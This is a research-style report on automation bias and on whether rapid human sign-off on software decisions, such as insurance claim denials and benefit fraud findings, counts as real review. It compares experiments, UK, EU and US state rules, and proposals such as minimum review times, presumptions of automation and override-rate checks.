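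*Albathani* remains a problem for people who challenge American benefit agencies. If a claimant showed only that a Michigan official approved 500 fraud findings in a day, the state would probably rely on the presumption of regularity. Stronger evidence would be a log like the one in the MiDAS case, which had the word "batch" in place of an employee's name.

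## Can people catch a machine's errors at speed, and do they do better with more time?

People tend to miss more of a machine's errors when they are rushed, but extra time doesn't guarantee that they will notice them. In one trial, doctors who had more than twelve minutes per case still followed wrong advice from a chatbot. Experts can make some judgments fairly well in ten seconds, mainly when everything they need is in front of them. The experiments therefore only partly support the claim that a real review takes longer than the reviewer spent.

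Most of this research concerns *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. Researchers usually plant mistakes in the machine's advice and count how often people follow them.

### Do hurried people miss more errors?

In *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020), 47 online workers predicted whether students would pass or fail a class, using ten facts about each student and a computer's prediction. They had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds per student and couldn't move on early. The researchers had reversed eight of the computer's correct predictions. The workers rejected 48% of the reversed predictions when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25.

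Each person saw only two reversed predictions at each time limit, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. The paper's confidence interval for the gain from 15 extra seconds runs from 1.5 to 27 percentage points.

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023), Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues asked people to solve logic puzzles by choosing a medicine for a sick alien. An AI recommended the best medicine in about 60% of puzzles, a second-best one in 20% and a wrong one in 20%. In the larger of two experiments, with 316 people, some participants saw timers meant to get them to finish each puzzle within a minute. Among people who saw the AI's recommendation from the start, those with timers averaged 41 seconds per puzzle and followed 59% of the wrong or second-best recommendations. Those without timers averaged 76 seconds and followed 41%.

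In 100 puzzles, the rushed group would follow about 24 poor recommendations instead of 16. But its average score was only slightly lower (0.74 out of 1 instead of 0.77), probably because most of the AI's advice was good. An insurer could likewise report good average accuracy for rushed reviewers, although the patients whose claims the software got wrong would be worse off.

The smaller experiment, in which 159 people alternated between timed and untimed shifts, found no clear increase in reliance on poor advice. People who had worked with a timer kept working fast without one. If claims reviewers behave the same way, an insurer that drops a daily quota may not get slower reviews straight away.

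Later work with experts found a smaller effect. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate on the screen. For half of the images, the experts had only ten seconds each.

In about 7% of AI-assisted estimates, an expert who had been on the right side of a clinically important threshold moved to the wrong side after seeing a wrong AI estimate. This happened 19 times with the time limit and 19 times without it, but the average error in these mistakes was larger with the limit, at 28 percentage points instead of 19. The experts also gave the AI more weight under time pressure. On a scale from 0 (ignoring its estimate) to 1 (adopting it completely), the average weight rose from 0.48 to 0.54.

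The experiment recorded so few mistakes that it could easily have missed a moderate increase in their number. Some of these mistakes may also have had nothing to do with the AI, because people who estimate a percentage twice rarely give the same answer.

*Offloading Score* (2026) cites seven studies as robust evidence that time pressure makes people rely more on tools. Rosbach and colleagues call the findings mixed, which seems more accurate. The results may differ partly because of what people see first. In an earlier experiment that Swaroop and colleagues describe, people answered alone before they saw the AI's advice, and giving them less time to reconsider usually made them rely on the AI less. Hurried people may keep the answer they already have, which in a claims department is usually the software's.

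### Does more time stop people from following wrong advice?

People in the 2020 experiment accepted a third of the reversed predictions even when they had 25 seconds. People also accept errors when they have much more time. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, an average of 12.5 minutes per case, and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT.

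Half of the physicians were offered ChatGPT's original suggestions. For the other half, the researchers added errors to the suggestions for three of the six cases. The first group scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and the second 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 points. If both groups did equally well on the three cases with unaltered advice, the difference on the other three was about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician, which summarises medical research, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on physicians who read the bad advice may have been larger still.

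The trial didn't vary the time limit, so the physicians might have done even worse with less time. But they had plenty of time to check the suggestions, and many evidently didn't check them well enough.

Radiologists did much worse in an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. The figures for inexperienced radiologists were 79.7% and 19.8%.

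A more recent radiography experiment, *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, found a much smaller effect. Participants gave a diagnosis before they saw the AI's feedback, and wrong feedback lowered their accuracy by 4.8 percentage points, or 9.6 among students. The two experiments differ in too many other ways to attribute the whole improvement to diagnosing first. But Swaroop and colleagues compared both orders in the same puzzles. Rushed people followed 44% of poor recommendations when they answered first, compared with 59% when they saw the AI's answer first. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* also reports that physicians deferred more to an AI when they saw its suggestion first.

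Starting with the machine's answer may also reduce the benefit of extra time. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, asked 393 people to act as city councillors and decide whether to accept a company's offer to deal with water pollution it had caused. They had either 10 or 30 minutes to decide and to justify the decision in an essay based on seven documents. Some could use a chatbot from the beginning, some only in the last third of the time, and some not at all.

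People who had the chatbot from the start wrote better essays when given 10 minutes, but people who had started alone tended to do better when given 30. The extra 20 minutes helped those who started alone a great deal but made only a modest difference to those who started with the chatbot. People who started with the chatbot also remembered less of the documents than people who never had it. The experiment included no planted errors, so it doesn't measure how many mistakes people catch, but it suggests that a reviewer who starts from a machine's summary may not use a longer review to read the file.

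Warnings can help without adding time. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians saw ChatGPT's suggestions for six cases, again with errors in three. Half of them also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings by three other AI models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others. Unlike a longer time limit, the warnings may have shown them which suggestions needed checking.

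### Can reviewers disagree often and still let bias through?

Reviewers were far from obedient to the AI in a study by the European Commission's research centre, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024). Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany. Each participant chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, for a job or a loan. One group decided alone, another had recommendations from an AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the third had recommendations from an AI that favoured men and Germans. The researchers warned the third group that following the AI might lead them to discriminate.

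The professionals were as likely to follow the biased AI as the fair one. They slightly favoured women without AI, but favoured men with the biased AI. Yet they hardly deferred to either system. Even when the AI gave one applicant a clearly better grade, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. Gaudeul and colleagues interpret this as aversion to algorithms, not automation bias.

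An employer with these reviewers could present their very high override rate as evidence that they made up their own minds, and they probably did. But their disagreements didn't target the AI's bias, so the bias still affected the results. The experiment didn't vary the time per pair, so it can't show whether a slower review would have been fairer.

### How many errors do people find in AI-generated work?

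Reviewers increasingly check text written by a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) collects several results from medicine. *EduPanel* (2026) reports an experiment in which experts checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos.

| Reviewers | Errors they were looking for | Share they caught |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | Planted omissions and factual errors | About 25% to 33% |
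| Teaching experts | Planted errors in an AI's ratings | 44% |
| Clinicians with the source document beside them | Omissions | 50.4% |
| Twelve radiologists | Missing words that the rest of the text made detectable | 61.8% on average, from 42% to 92% |

The tasks differ too much to rank the reviewers, but people missed a large share of the errors in each one. In *EduPanel*, experts caught 29% of planted errors that shifted a rating by two points and 55% of those that shifted it by four. They also objected to 10% of the AI's correct ratings, so part of their success came from general suspicion.

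More encouragingly, *For the record*, a review of software that turns medical conversations into notes, reports that human checking reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Misheard words often make a sentence look odd, but a reviewer may see no sign on the page that the software left out a symptom. In simulations of newer AI tools, clinicians spent an average of 4.5 minutes editing each draft.

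Omissions are especially worrying in claims review. If software summarises a patient's records and leaves out a recent fall, a doctor won't learn about it by reading the summary more slowly and has to open the records instead.

### Which judgments can experts make in seconds?

The pathologists in Rosbach and colleagues' study lost little accuracy when limited to ten seconds. When they worked alone, their estimates were off by an average of 13.6 percentage points without the limit and 15.3 with it. With the AI's help, their average errors were 11.7 and 12.2 points, a difference that could be due to chance. Pathologists normally estimate tumour cells at a glance because counting them takes too long, so the time limit was not far from their usual practice.

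Written medical cases take much longer. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, physicians spent about 604 seconds per case with a language model and 635 without one. An earlier trial, reported in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, found averages of 519 and 565 seconds, respectively. That trial gave physicians an hour for up to six cases, so the averages partly reflect the schedule, though participants chose to spend most of the hour.

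In the first of these trials, physicians with the language model scored 27.5 percentage points higher than the comparison group. Both groups spent about the same time, so an auditor could not have told from the time logs alone which group did better.

The pathologists could be quick because the whole image was on the screen and they had made the same kind of estimate many times. A medical director who checks whether a diagnosis code is on a familiar list is in a similar position, and Cigna describes its doctors' task this way. Deciding whether an older patient still needs a nursing facility is much closer to a written case, because the doctor has to combine notes from several days. Deciding whether someone meant to defraud an unemployment agency is also much closer to a written case.

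### How do claims and benefits files differ from the experiments?

Experimenters often have trouble making participants care about the task. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Many of the nine used online workers who had no knowledge of the task and no stake in the result. The evidence for automation bias was much weaker when experts did tasks from their own jobs. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants asked for AI advice much less often when money depended on their answers.

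Claims reviewers are trained and do the task every day, so they may be more careful than online workers. But a wrong refusal mainly harms the patient, and if the insurer rewards reviewers for the number of files they close, that incentive could make them less careful.

Errors are probably also rarer in practice than in experiments, where the AI's advice was wrong for three of six medical cases and 12 of 40 mammograms. When errors are rare, people may stop looking for them.

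Checking less can even be sensible. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes an experiment in which an AI reviewer checks company figures. The reviewer is told that a full check takes 27 minutes and a missed error loses 10 hours, so a full check is worthwhile only if more than 4.5% of the drafts contain an error. The same calculation applies to human reviewers, and an insurer that counts only its own costs may treat wrongly refusing a patient as a much smaller loss than 10 hours of work.

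Several other differences probably make real reviewers worse at catching errors. Real files are often long, and *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more to an AI as its output gets harder to verify. Correcting the machine can also take more work than agreeing with it, as in the design consultants proposed for Michigan's unemployment agency. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort.

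As Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge, doctors are usually rushed by a large caseload, not by a ten-second countdown. A reviewer with 400 files in a day can slow down for a difficult one, but may be tired by the 300th.

Direct evidence about benefits reviewers is scarce. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of reviews in the main US food-benefit programme, assumes that reviewers correct 80% of the real errors an AI flags. This is higher than any average in the table above, though a flag tells the reviewer where to look. This assumption affects the results, because 17 jurisdictions reach the simulation's target through AI-only review if reviewers correct 60% of flagged errors, and 21 do if reviewers correct all of them. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes most controlled studies of AI oversight as artificial. An insurer or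 agency could get better evidence by planting known errors among its own files.

### Is slow review real and fast review empty?

These experiments measure whether people reach the right answer, but the legal question is often whether a person considered the case at all. The physicians in Pakistan presumably read the cases and could reject the chatbot's suggestions, so a court might well call their work a real review even when their diagnosis was wrong. Because people can read a case and still get it wrong, a missed error is weak evidence that nobody looked, unless the error would have been obvious to anyone who opened the file.

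A long review is also a poor defence on its own. If an insurer's doctors spend ten minutes on each file, they have time to examine it, but the insurer still has to show that they looked at something other than the software's recommendation and were free to reject that recommendation.

How much a short review proves depends on the length of the file. In the 2020 experiment, people were about 1.4 times as likely to reject a wrong prediction when they had 25 seconds as when they had 10, but even in 10 seconds they rejected nearly half. If a claimant shows that a reviewer spent 10 seconds on a case with only ten facts, that probably proves the review was worse than a longer one would have been, but not that no review took place. If the reviewer had to consider 1,500 words, even 25 seconds is far too short.

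The shortest time limit in these experiments was ten seconds, more than eight times the average review time of 1.2 seconds alleged against Cigna, so the experiments can't show how well a doctor compares two codes in 1.2 seconds.

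## What do newer laws say a reviewer must do?

Britain's 2025 data law, California's privacy regulations and the EU's AI Act describe what a reviewer must understand, look at and be able to change. Neither they nor the recent health insurance laws of California, Arizona, Texas and Maryland set a minimum review time or cap a reviewer's caseload. California's privacy agency does, however, treat spending the necessary time as part of a reviewer's duty to analyse a case, and the British regulator expects reviewers to have a "manageable caseload".

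### One British Act, three tests

The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* uses different tests of human involvement for different organisations. Businesses and most public bodies have been subject to a test of "meaningful human involvement" since 5 February 2026. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling, but the Act doesn't define "meaningful".

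The police and other law enforcement bodies face almost the same test, except that they can withhold the usual safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation. If they do, they must reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with a person taking a meaningful part.

The test for the intelligence services is much weaker. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process lacks "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". An officer who approved 400 recommendations in a minute would pass this test if they could have rejected any of them, so the speed of review would be almost useless as evidence against the agency. Parliament chose different words for everyone else, which helps claimants in cases against other bodies because it suggests that meaningful involvement requires more than an opportunity to reject a decision.

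The Secretary of State can also specify when human involvement does or doesn't count as meaningful, through regulations that need Parliament's approval but not a new Act. The regulations could exclude reviews shorter than a set time, or accept a quick click as meaningful in cases that depend on one fact.

### What the British regulator adds

The ICO's draft guidance of March 2026 says more about when a review happens than how long it takes. The reviewer has to act while the recommendation can still change, and the organisation should keep a record of how the reviewer was involved. The guidance doesn't say the record must include how long the review took.

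Two other passages from the ICO bear on Cigna's argument that most of the judgment went into writing its coverage policy. The ICO says that designing a system doesn't count as meaningful involvement in its decisions, because the design comes long before anyone decides about a particular person. But it says that a system may not be making a decision at all if it only applies a simple rule that a human set. Its example is a shop's payment system that accepts some cards and rejects others.

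A British insurer that matched billing codes against a fixed list would presumably cite the payment cards as a comparison. The comparison is weak if the insurer's refusal letter calls a test medically unnecessary, because medical necessity is a judgment about the patient.

The ICO comes closest to taking a view on review speed in its work on hiring. *Meaningful human involvement* describes a manager whose software marks job applicants red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review every score and can open each applicant's answers. In practice, the manager concentrates on the green applicants and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO considers the red rejections solely automated.

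The ICO looks at the review each applicant got rather than an average across applicants, so it accepts that one hiring round can contain both human and automated decisions.

The employers the ICO questioned could not consistently show how they stopped managers from relying too heavily on scores when application numbers were high. This makes workload relevant, but the ICO gives no figure for it. The ICO also doesn't say how long a glance lasts, and a glance may be enough to reject an applicant who lacks a required driving licence.

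Under the ICO's separate audit advice, *Human review*, organisations should give reviewers a manageable caseload and enough resources to spend "appropriate time" on their tasks. They should also log each time a reviewer overrides the AI, with the reasons. Optionally, they can use "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information to test whether the reviewer's input is meaningful.

None of this sets a figure that an auditor can enforce. But an organisation that tells the ICO its reviewers have manageable caseloads will struggle to support that claim if it hasn't counted the cases or estimated how long each one takes.

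The ICO was already concerned about pressure on reviewers before the new Act. In 2019, Data Protection Report noted that the ICO wanted reviewers to be confident that they would not be penalised for overriding the system. Patients suing UnitedHealth allege that it disciplined staff for departing from predictions. If it did, it would have failed to meet that expectation even if staff had an hour for every file.

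### A second review has a deadline but no minimum length

An organisation that admits its decision was solely automated must let the person affected ask for human intervention afterwards. According to the ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), the reviewer should then consider any new evidence the person sends as well as the data the system used.

The organisation normally has one month to act on the request, and can take two more if the case is complex or the person has made several requests. This deadline limits how long the person waits. A reviewer could leave the request in a queue for 29 days and then spend ten seconds on it, so the time taken to reply is poor evidence of how careful the review was.

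The ICO also wants organisations to monitor the results. If reviewers regularly change decisions that people challenge, the software may have a problem. The ICO's 2019 warning was about reviewers who routinely agree with the software, so an organisation that follows both pieces of advice will have to investigate both very high and very low override rates.

All this guidance has limited legal force for now. ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) describes the March text as a consultation draft and keeps the previous version available until the new one is final. On 13 November 2026, ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described its guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming.

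Regulations in force since 12 May 2026 require the ICO to write a statutory code of practice, according to Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026). The law firm expects that courts will have to take the final code into account in relevant cases, as will the ICO when it enforces the law. If the ICO moved the advice about manageable caseloads from the audit material into the code, claimants could rely on it much more heavily.

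### California's three-part test

California's privacy regulations apply to technology that replaces, or substantially replaces, human decision-making. A business falls under them if it uses the technology's output to make a significant decision without human involvement. The definition, which Faegre Drinker's *CPPA Approves Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology, Risk Assessments, Cybersecurity Audits* quotes, requires the human reviewer to do or have three things:

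1. The reviewer must know how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision.
2. The reviewer must review and analyse the output, along with any other information relevant to making or changing the decision.
3. The reviewer must have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

Failing any one of them is enough to lose the status of human involvement.

A business that fails the test can still automate the decision, but it must notify people beforehand, let them opt out unless an exception applies, and explain the logic and outcome if they ask. One exception covers businesses that let people appeal to a human. As in Britain, a nominal review matters mainly because it triggers duties that the business may have ignored.

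The regulations took effect on 1 January 2026 (Thompson Coburn, 2026), but businesses don't have to follow the rules on automated decisions until 1 January 2027 (California Privacy Protection Agency, *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy*, 2025). As of December 2026, then, no enforcement case can have shown how the agency will treat a very fast review.

### Why California left out the word "time"

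The first draft of the regulations would also have covered technology that substantially *facilitated* a human decision. In 2025 the agency narrowed this to technology that substantially *replaces* one. CPPA's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* explains that the agency wanted to concentrate on a riskier use, simplify compliance and align with other jurisdictions. The change makes evidence about reviewers much more important, because a business now falls outside the rules if a person makes a genuine decision with the software's help. Under the first draft, that business could still have been covered.

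Some commenters on the revised draft saw this as a loophole. They warned that minimal human involvement would exempt companies from the rules, and that automation bias would grow as AI became normal at work. They asked for reasonable guidelines on how many tasks a reviewer should complete, and proposed wording that would require the reviewer to have "sufficient authority, resources, and time".

The CPPA refused. In *FSOR Appendix B*, which contains its replies to the comments, it says the duty to analyse the output already "includes devoting the necessary time and resources". It describes the definition as a performance-based standard and adds that a business can't certify itself out of the rules.

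This reply helps a claimant even though the proposal failed. The agency dropped the word because it thought the duty already covered it, so a company can't easily argue that California considers time irrelevant. But the reply isn't part of the regulation, and a court could decide for itself what "analyse" requires. The agency also doesn't explain how to work out the necessary time, so both sides would still need evidence about the files.

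Businesses, by contrast, feared that a person could never review all the "relevant" information, and suggested changing the word to "necessary". They also wanted reviewers to analyse outputs when appropriate, without having to look at every result. The agency kept "relevant" but wrote that a reviewer clearly doesn't have to analyse *all* information.

That answer allows for some fast reviews. If only 180 words of a 1,500-word file bear on the decision, a reviewer reading at an average speed could just finish them in the 45 seconds from the earlier invented example. But the company would have to show how the reviewer found those 180 words. If the software picked them out, the reviewer may have missed whatever it left out.

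California requires a written risk assessment for certain uses of personal data. The agency also deleted a proposed requirement that this assessment identify certain policies, procedures and training for automated decisions, and it removed language about evaluating the need for human involvement. Claimants in Europe can compare an organisation's own description of its reviews with its logs, but because of these deletions, claimants in California may find no such description.

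The agency also removed "insurance" from the list of significant decisions but kept healthcare services. An insurer that refuses to pay for a scan would probably argue that it made an insurance decision and did not deny care. The patient could answer that people often go without treatment when nobody will pay for it. The patient probably has a stronger argument under health insurance law, which has more rules on who may refuse to pay.

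### The EU's AI Act and the proposed change to Article 22

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires companies that build high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. The article doesn't define when a decision counts as human.

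Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A claimant could argue that support includes enough time, but the Act doesn't specify this. If a system has an excellent override button but staff never have time to use it, the developer may have met its duties under Article 14, and the claimant's complaint would be against the employer or agency using the system.

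The Act has firmer rules for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd against a watchlist. Two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for areas such as law enforcement and border control. The system must log when each use began and ended and who checked the results. These logs could show that two people confirmed hundreds of matches in a few minutes, though the Act doesn't limit how fast they may work. Users of other high-risk systems must generally keep the automatic logs for at least six months, but those logs need not show how long a person spent on each case.

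High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring and eligibility for public benefits. For health insurance, the list covers assessing risk and setting prices, so it may not cover a tool that only recommends refusing claims.

These duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit scoring. An applicant rejected before the duties apply can't rely on them.

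In the same package, known as the Digital Omnibus, the Commission proposed changing the GDPR so that an organisation could rely on the contract exception in Article 22 even if a person could have made the decision. For the employer with tens of thousands of applications, it would no longer matter whether staff could have read them all with enough effort.

The proposal doesn't define human involvement or set a review time. If it becomes law, fewer lenders and employers will need to claim that a person made the decision, because automated decisions will be easier to defend under the contract exception. They will still have to provide the required safeguards. The European Parliament and the Council must approve the change, and the existing Article 22 applies until it takes effect.

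### Health insurance laws

The state laws on insurance refusals generally say more about what a reviewer must read than the privacy laws do. California's SB 1120, in force since 1 January 2025, lists what a licensed professional must consider. It also requires any software the insurer uses to consider the individual patient and not rely solely on data about a group.

California's statute limits how long an insurer can take to decide, but it sets no minimum time for a review. An insurer normally has five business days to decide whether to approve care in advance, or 72 hours if the patient faces a serious and imminent threat to health. These limits protect patients from delay, but they also give an insurer with too few doctors a reason to hurry the ones it has.

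Arizona requires a medical director to "individually review" each denial, so a director who approved a batch of 50 denials with one click would have to show some earlier review of each patient's case. A director who opened each of the 50 files for 20 seconds would be much harder to challenge, unless the claimant could show that the files took longer to understand.

Texas went further with Senate Bill 815, in force since 1 September 2025. It bars companies that check whether care is medically necessary from using an automated system to make a refusal "wholly or partly". A doctor's approval might therefore not make a refusal lawful if the software made part of the decision. Extreme speed could help show that it did, because a doctor who spent two seconds on a complex case must have taken the conclusion from another source. The state's insurance commissioner can audit a company's use of such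 systems, which would be one way to get the logs.

Maryland's House Bill 820, in force since 1 October 2025, is closer to the Californian model. Software may not deny, delay or modify care, and insurers must review the performance and results of their tools at least every quarter. These reviews might reveal that a tool recommends too many refusals, but not necessarily that doctors approve them without reading them.

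Since January 2024, a federal rule has required Medicare Advantage plans to consider each patient's medical history, the doctor's recommendations and the clinical notes when deciding whether care is medically necessary. In February 2024 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, told insurers that under this rule they may use software to help predict how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital, but can't end coverage based on that prediction alone.

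This guidance addresses almost exactly what UnitedHealth's patients allege about nH Predict. A claimant could point out that a doctor who had a minute for 40 pages of notes can't have considered them all. A claimant could also point out that ending coverage because the predicted date had arrived breaks the rule, even if the doctor spent an hour on the review.

### The rules compared

| Rule | What the human must do | Does it address review speed or workload? | Who enforces it |
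|---|---|---|---|
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Have a "meaningful" part in the decision | No, but ministers could add this by regulation | ICO and the courts |
| ICO guidance and audit advice | Consider the relevant data and be able to change the result before it applies | Audit advice only: manageable caseload and appropriate time | Not binding in itself; the ICO uses it to interpret the law |
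| California privacy regulations | Understand the output, analyse it with other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision | Not in the text; the agency says analysis includes the necessary time | CPPA and the state attorney general |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Be able to understand, question, override and stop the system | No | National market surveillance authorities |
| EU GDPR, Article 22, and the proposed amendment | Have real influence on the result, if the decision is to count as human | No | Data protection authorities and the courts |
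| California SB 1120 | Determine medical necessity after considering the individual case | No | State managed care and insurance departments |
| Arizona HB 2175 | Individually review each medical-necessity denial and use independent judgment | No | State insurance department |
| Texas SB 815 | Make the refusal without an automated system deciding any part of it | No | State insurance department |
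| Maryland HB 820 | Make the decision to deny, delay or modify care, which software may not do | No | Maryland Insurance Administration |
| Medicare Advantage rules | Base the decision on the patient's history, doctor's advice and clinical notes | No | CMS |

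## Would a minimum review time work better than other tests of the reviewer?

A fixed minimum review time would expose the most extreme cases of nominal review with little effort, but it can't show whether a reviewer would ever disagree with the software. It works best when the items under review are alike, as they are for laboratory staff who screen cervical smears. For files as varied as insurance claims, it would probably be better to make an organisation prove that its reviews are real when they take less than a certain time. Some of the best proof would come from planting known errors among the files to see whether reviewers catch them.

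### How American laboratories limit speed

In 1987 the Wall Street Journal reported on several women who were harmed because laboratories missed abnormal cells in their Pap smears. Screeners at some of the laboratories examined 200 slides a day or more (Birdsong 2012, *Determining Workload with GYN Cytology Automated Screening Devices*). Congress passed a law in 1988, and regulations in 1993 limited each screener to 100 slides a day.

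The screener has to spread those 100 slides over at least eight hours, or 4.8 minutes each. Someone who screens for only four hours may examine 50. In *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers*, Paxton (2010) quotes the laboratory inspector Robert Bredt, who points out that a laboratory with one slide a year could in theory break the rule by examining it in four minutes.

The limit is easy to enforce. *Informatics applied to cytology* explains that laboratories must record how many slides each person examined and for how many hours, and Bredt checks these records with a calculator. He had never known a laboratory to catch a violation itself. The rule and the penalty are also clear in advance. After a violation, the laboratory has to re-examine every slide that the person screened that day.

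A similar limit would make some disputes about insurance claims much shorter. One Cigna doctor reportedly refused about 60,000 claims in a month. A minimum of just 30 seconds a claim would allow at most 19,200 in 160 working hours, so a regulator could establish a violation from the count alone, without settling the argument about the 1.2-second figure.

The American rule limits the average, so a screener can spend one minute on an easy slide and more than eight on a hard one. A minimum for each file would not allow this.

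### Where a fixed minimum goes wrong

Any specific minimum review time is partly arbitrary. The reference site PathologyOutlines lists daily limits of 100 slides in the United States, 80 in Canada, 70 in Australia, 32 in the United Kingdom and 25 to 50 in Italy. Over an eight-hour day, the British limit would allow 15 minutes a slide, compared with about five under the American limit.

Ann Moriarty, a pathologist whom Paxton interviewed, says that the American numbers had no scientific backing. She thinks the right limit depends on what share of abnormal slides a laboratory wants to catch. *Cytology Workload Issues* (Gutierrez, 2016) reports that a later government study timed 102 screeners and found a median of close to 4.8 minutes for a full examination. That gives the limit some support, although half of the examinations took longer.

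Claims and benefits files vary far more than slides do. Twelve minutes would be ample for checking whether an insurance policy had lapsed. But DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting body, proposed giving a person 12 minutes to review an AI-generated plan for repealing regulations. The legal blog Notice & Comment argued that an agency that did this would be abdicating its duty to deliberate.

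Regulators could set different times for different kinds of case, as they already do for slides. Some laboratories use software that picks out the parts of a slide most likely to contain abnormal cells. If the screener sees nothing abnormal there, the slide counts as half a slide, or 2.4 minutes. Otherwise the screener must examine the whole slide, which counts as one and a half slides, or 7.2 minutes.

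This allows extra time for difficult slides, but it also gives a screener with a quota a reason not to find problems, because finding one takes three times as long as finding none. The screener gets the extra time only if the software picked out something suspicious. A claims reviewer who read only highlighted passages would have the same difficulty.

A minimum can also add many hours of work. The invented reviewer who closed 12,000 files in 150 hours would need 1,000 hours at five minutes each. If the minimum applied only to 2,000 refusals, they would take 167 hours. That seems a reasonable amount of time where the law requires a doctor only for refusals, though limiting the minimum to refusals would give a hurried reviewer a reason to approve doubtful claims.

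The most serious weakness of a minimum review time is that an organisation can comply without improving its reviews. A reviewer can open a file, answer email for five minutes and click "confirm". The software could disable the button until the time is up, but this would only ensure that the reviewer waits. A minimum also wouldn't address the UnitedHealth patients' complaint that staff weren't free to disagree.

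Limits can also become targets. Moriarty told Paxton that laboratories may treat the maximum as "something to shoot for", and Bredt estimated that laboratories set at least 95% of screeners' individual limits at the legal maximum. Gill (2012), in *Automated Cytology Workload*, thought that almost any lower limit would help but that "adjusting numbers alone is insufficient".

### Making the organisation prove that its reviews are real

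A minimum review time could instead shift the burden of proof. If reviews took less than the minimum on average, a court or regulator would presume that they were nominal unless the organisation produced evidence to the contrary. German courts already presume that a bank relied on a credit score if it refused credit soon after receiving the score.

Two existing proposals come close to this. In *Liable, but Not in Control?*, Wagner (2019) calls a system "quasi-automated" if people merely rubber-stamp its results. Wagner would apply the rules on full automation to such systems and require companies to meet minimum standards before they could benefit from having a human involved.

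The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions use personal data, recommends "a presumption of automation by default" wherever reviewers rely heavily on a system's recommendations. But its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) offers this as advice on designing oversight, not as an interpretation of the law. Neither proposal sets a review speed that would trigger the presumption.

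A regulator could set a minimum review time by timing careful reviewers on a sample of each kind of file. Suppose they average six minutes on medical-necessity refusals, and their daily average falls below four minutes on only one day in twenty (invented figures). An insurer whose doctors regularly averaged less than four minutes would then have to explain how they work.

The threshold for a presumption can be stricter than a legal minimum, because a mistake does less damage. A team of unusually quick experts would have to show how they reached their decisions, whereas a four-minute minimum would force them to slow down for no reason.

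The organisation would need more than a written procedure. It could produce the log for each file, the summaries that assistants prepared, the reviewers' reasons for agreeing or disagreeing, and the results of tests of whether reviewers could find mistakes. Florida lawmakers have proposed record-keeping duties that would supply some of this evidence, according to Insurance Business' *Florida lawmakers propose mandatory human review for claim denials*. Insurers would have to record who made each denial, who reviewed it, the date and time, and the basis for it, including anything an automated system provided. The reviewer would also have to analyse the facts before checking the software's answer.

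Such a presumption would still depend on somebody complaining or a regulator asking questions. Organisations would probably aim for an average just above the threshold, as laboratories aim for 100 slides. For American public agencies, the legislature would have to override the courts' usual presumption that officials have done their duty.

### What an override rate can show

Override rates are as cheap to calculate as review times, and they say more about the outcome. Suppose software makes 10,000 recommendations and errs in 5% of them, while reviewers change 0.5%. There are 500 errors and only 50 changes, so even if every change is right, the reviewers catch at most a tenth of the errors:

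largest possible share of errors caught = override rate ÷ error rate

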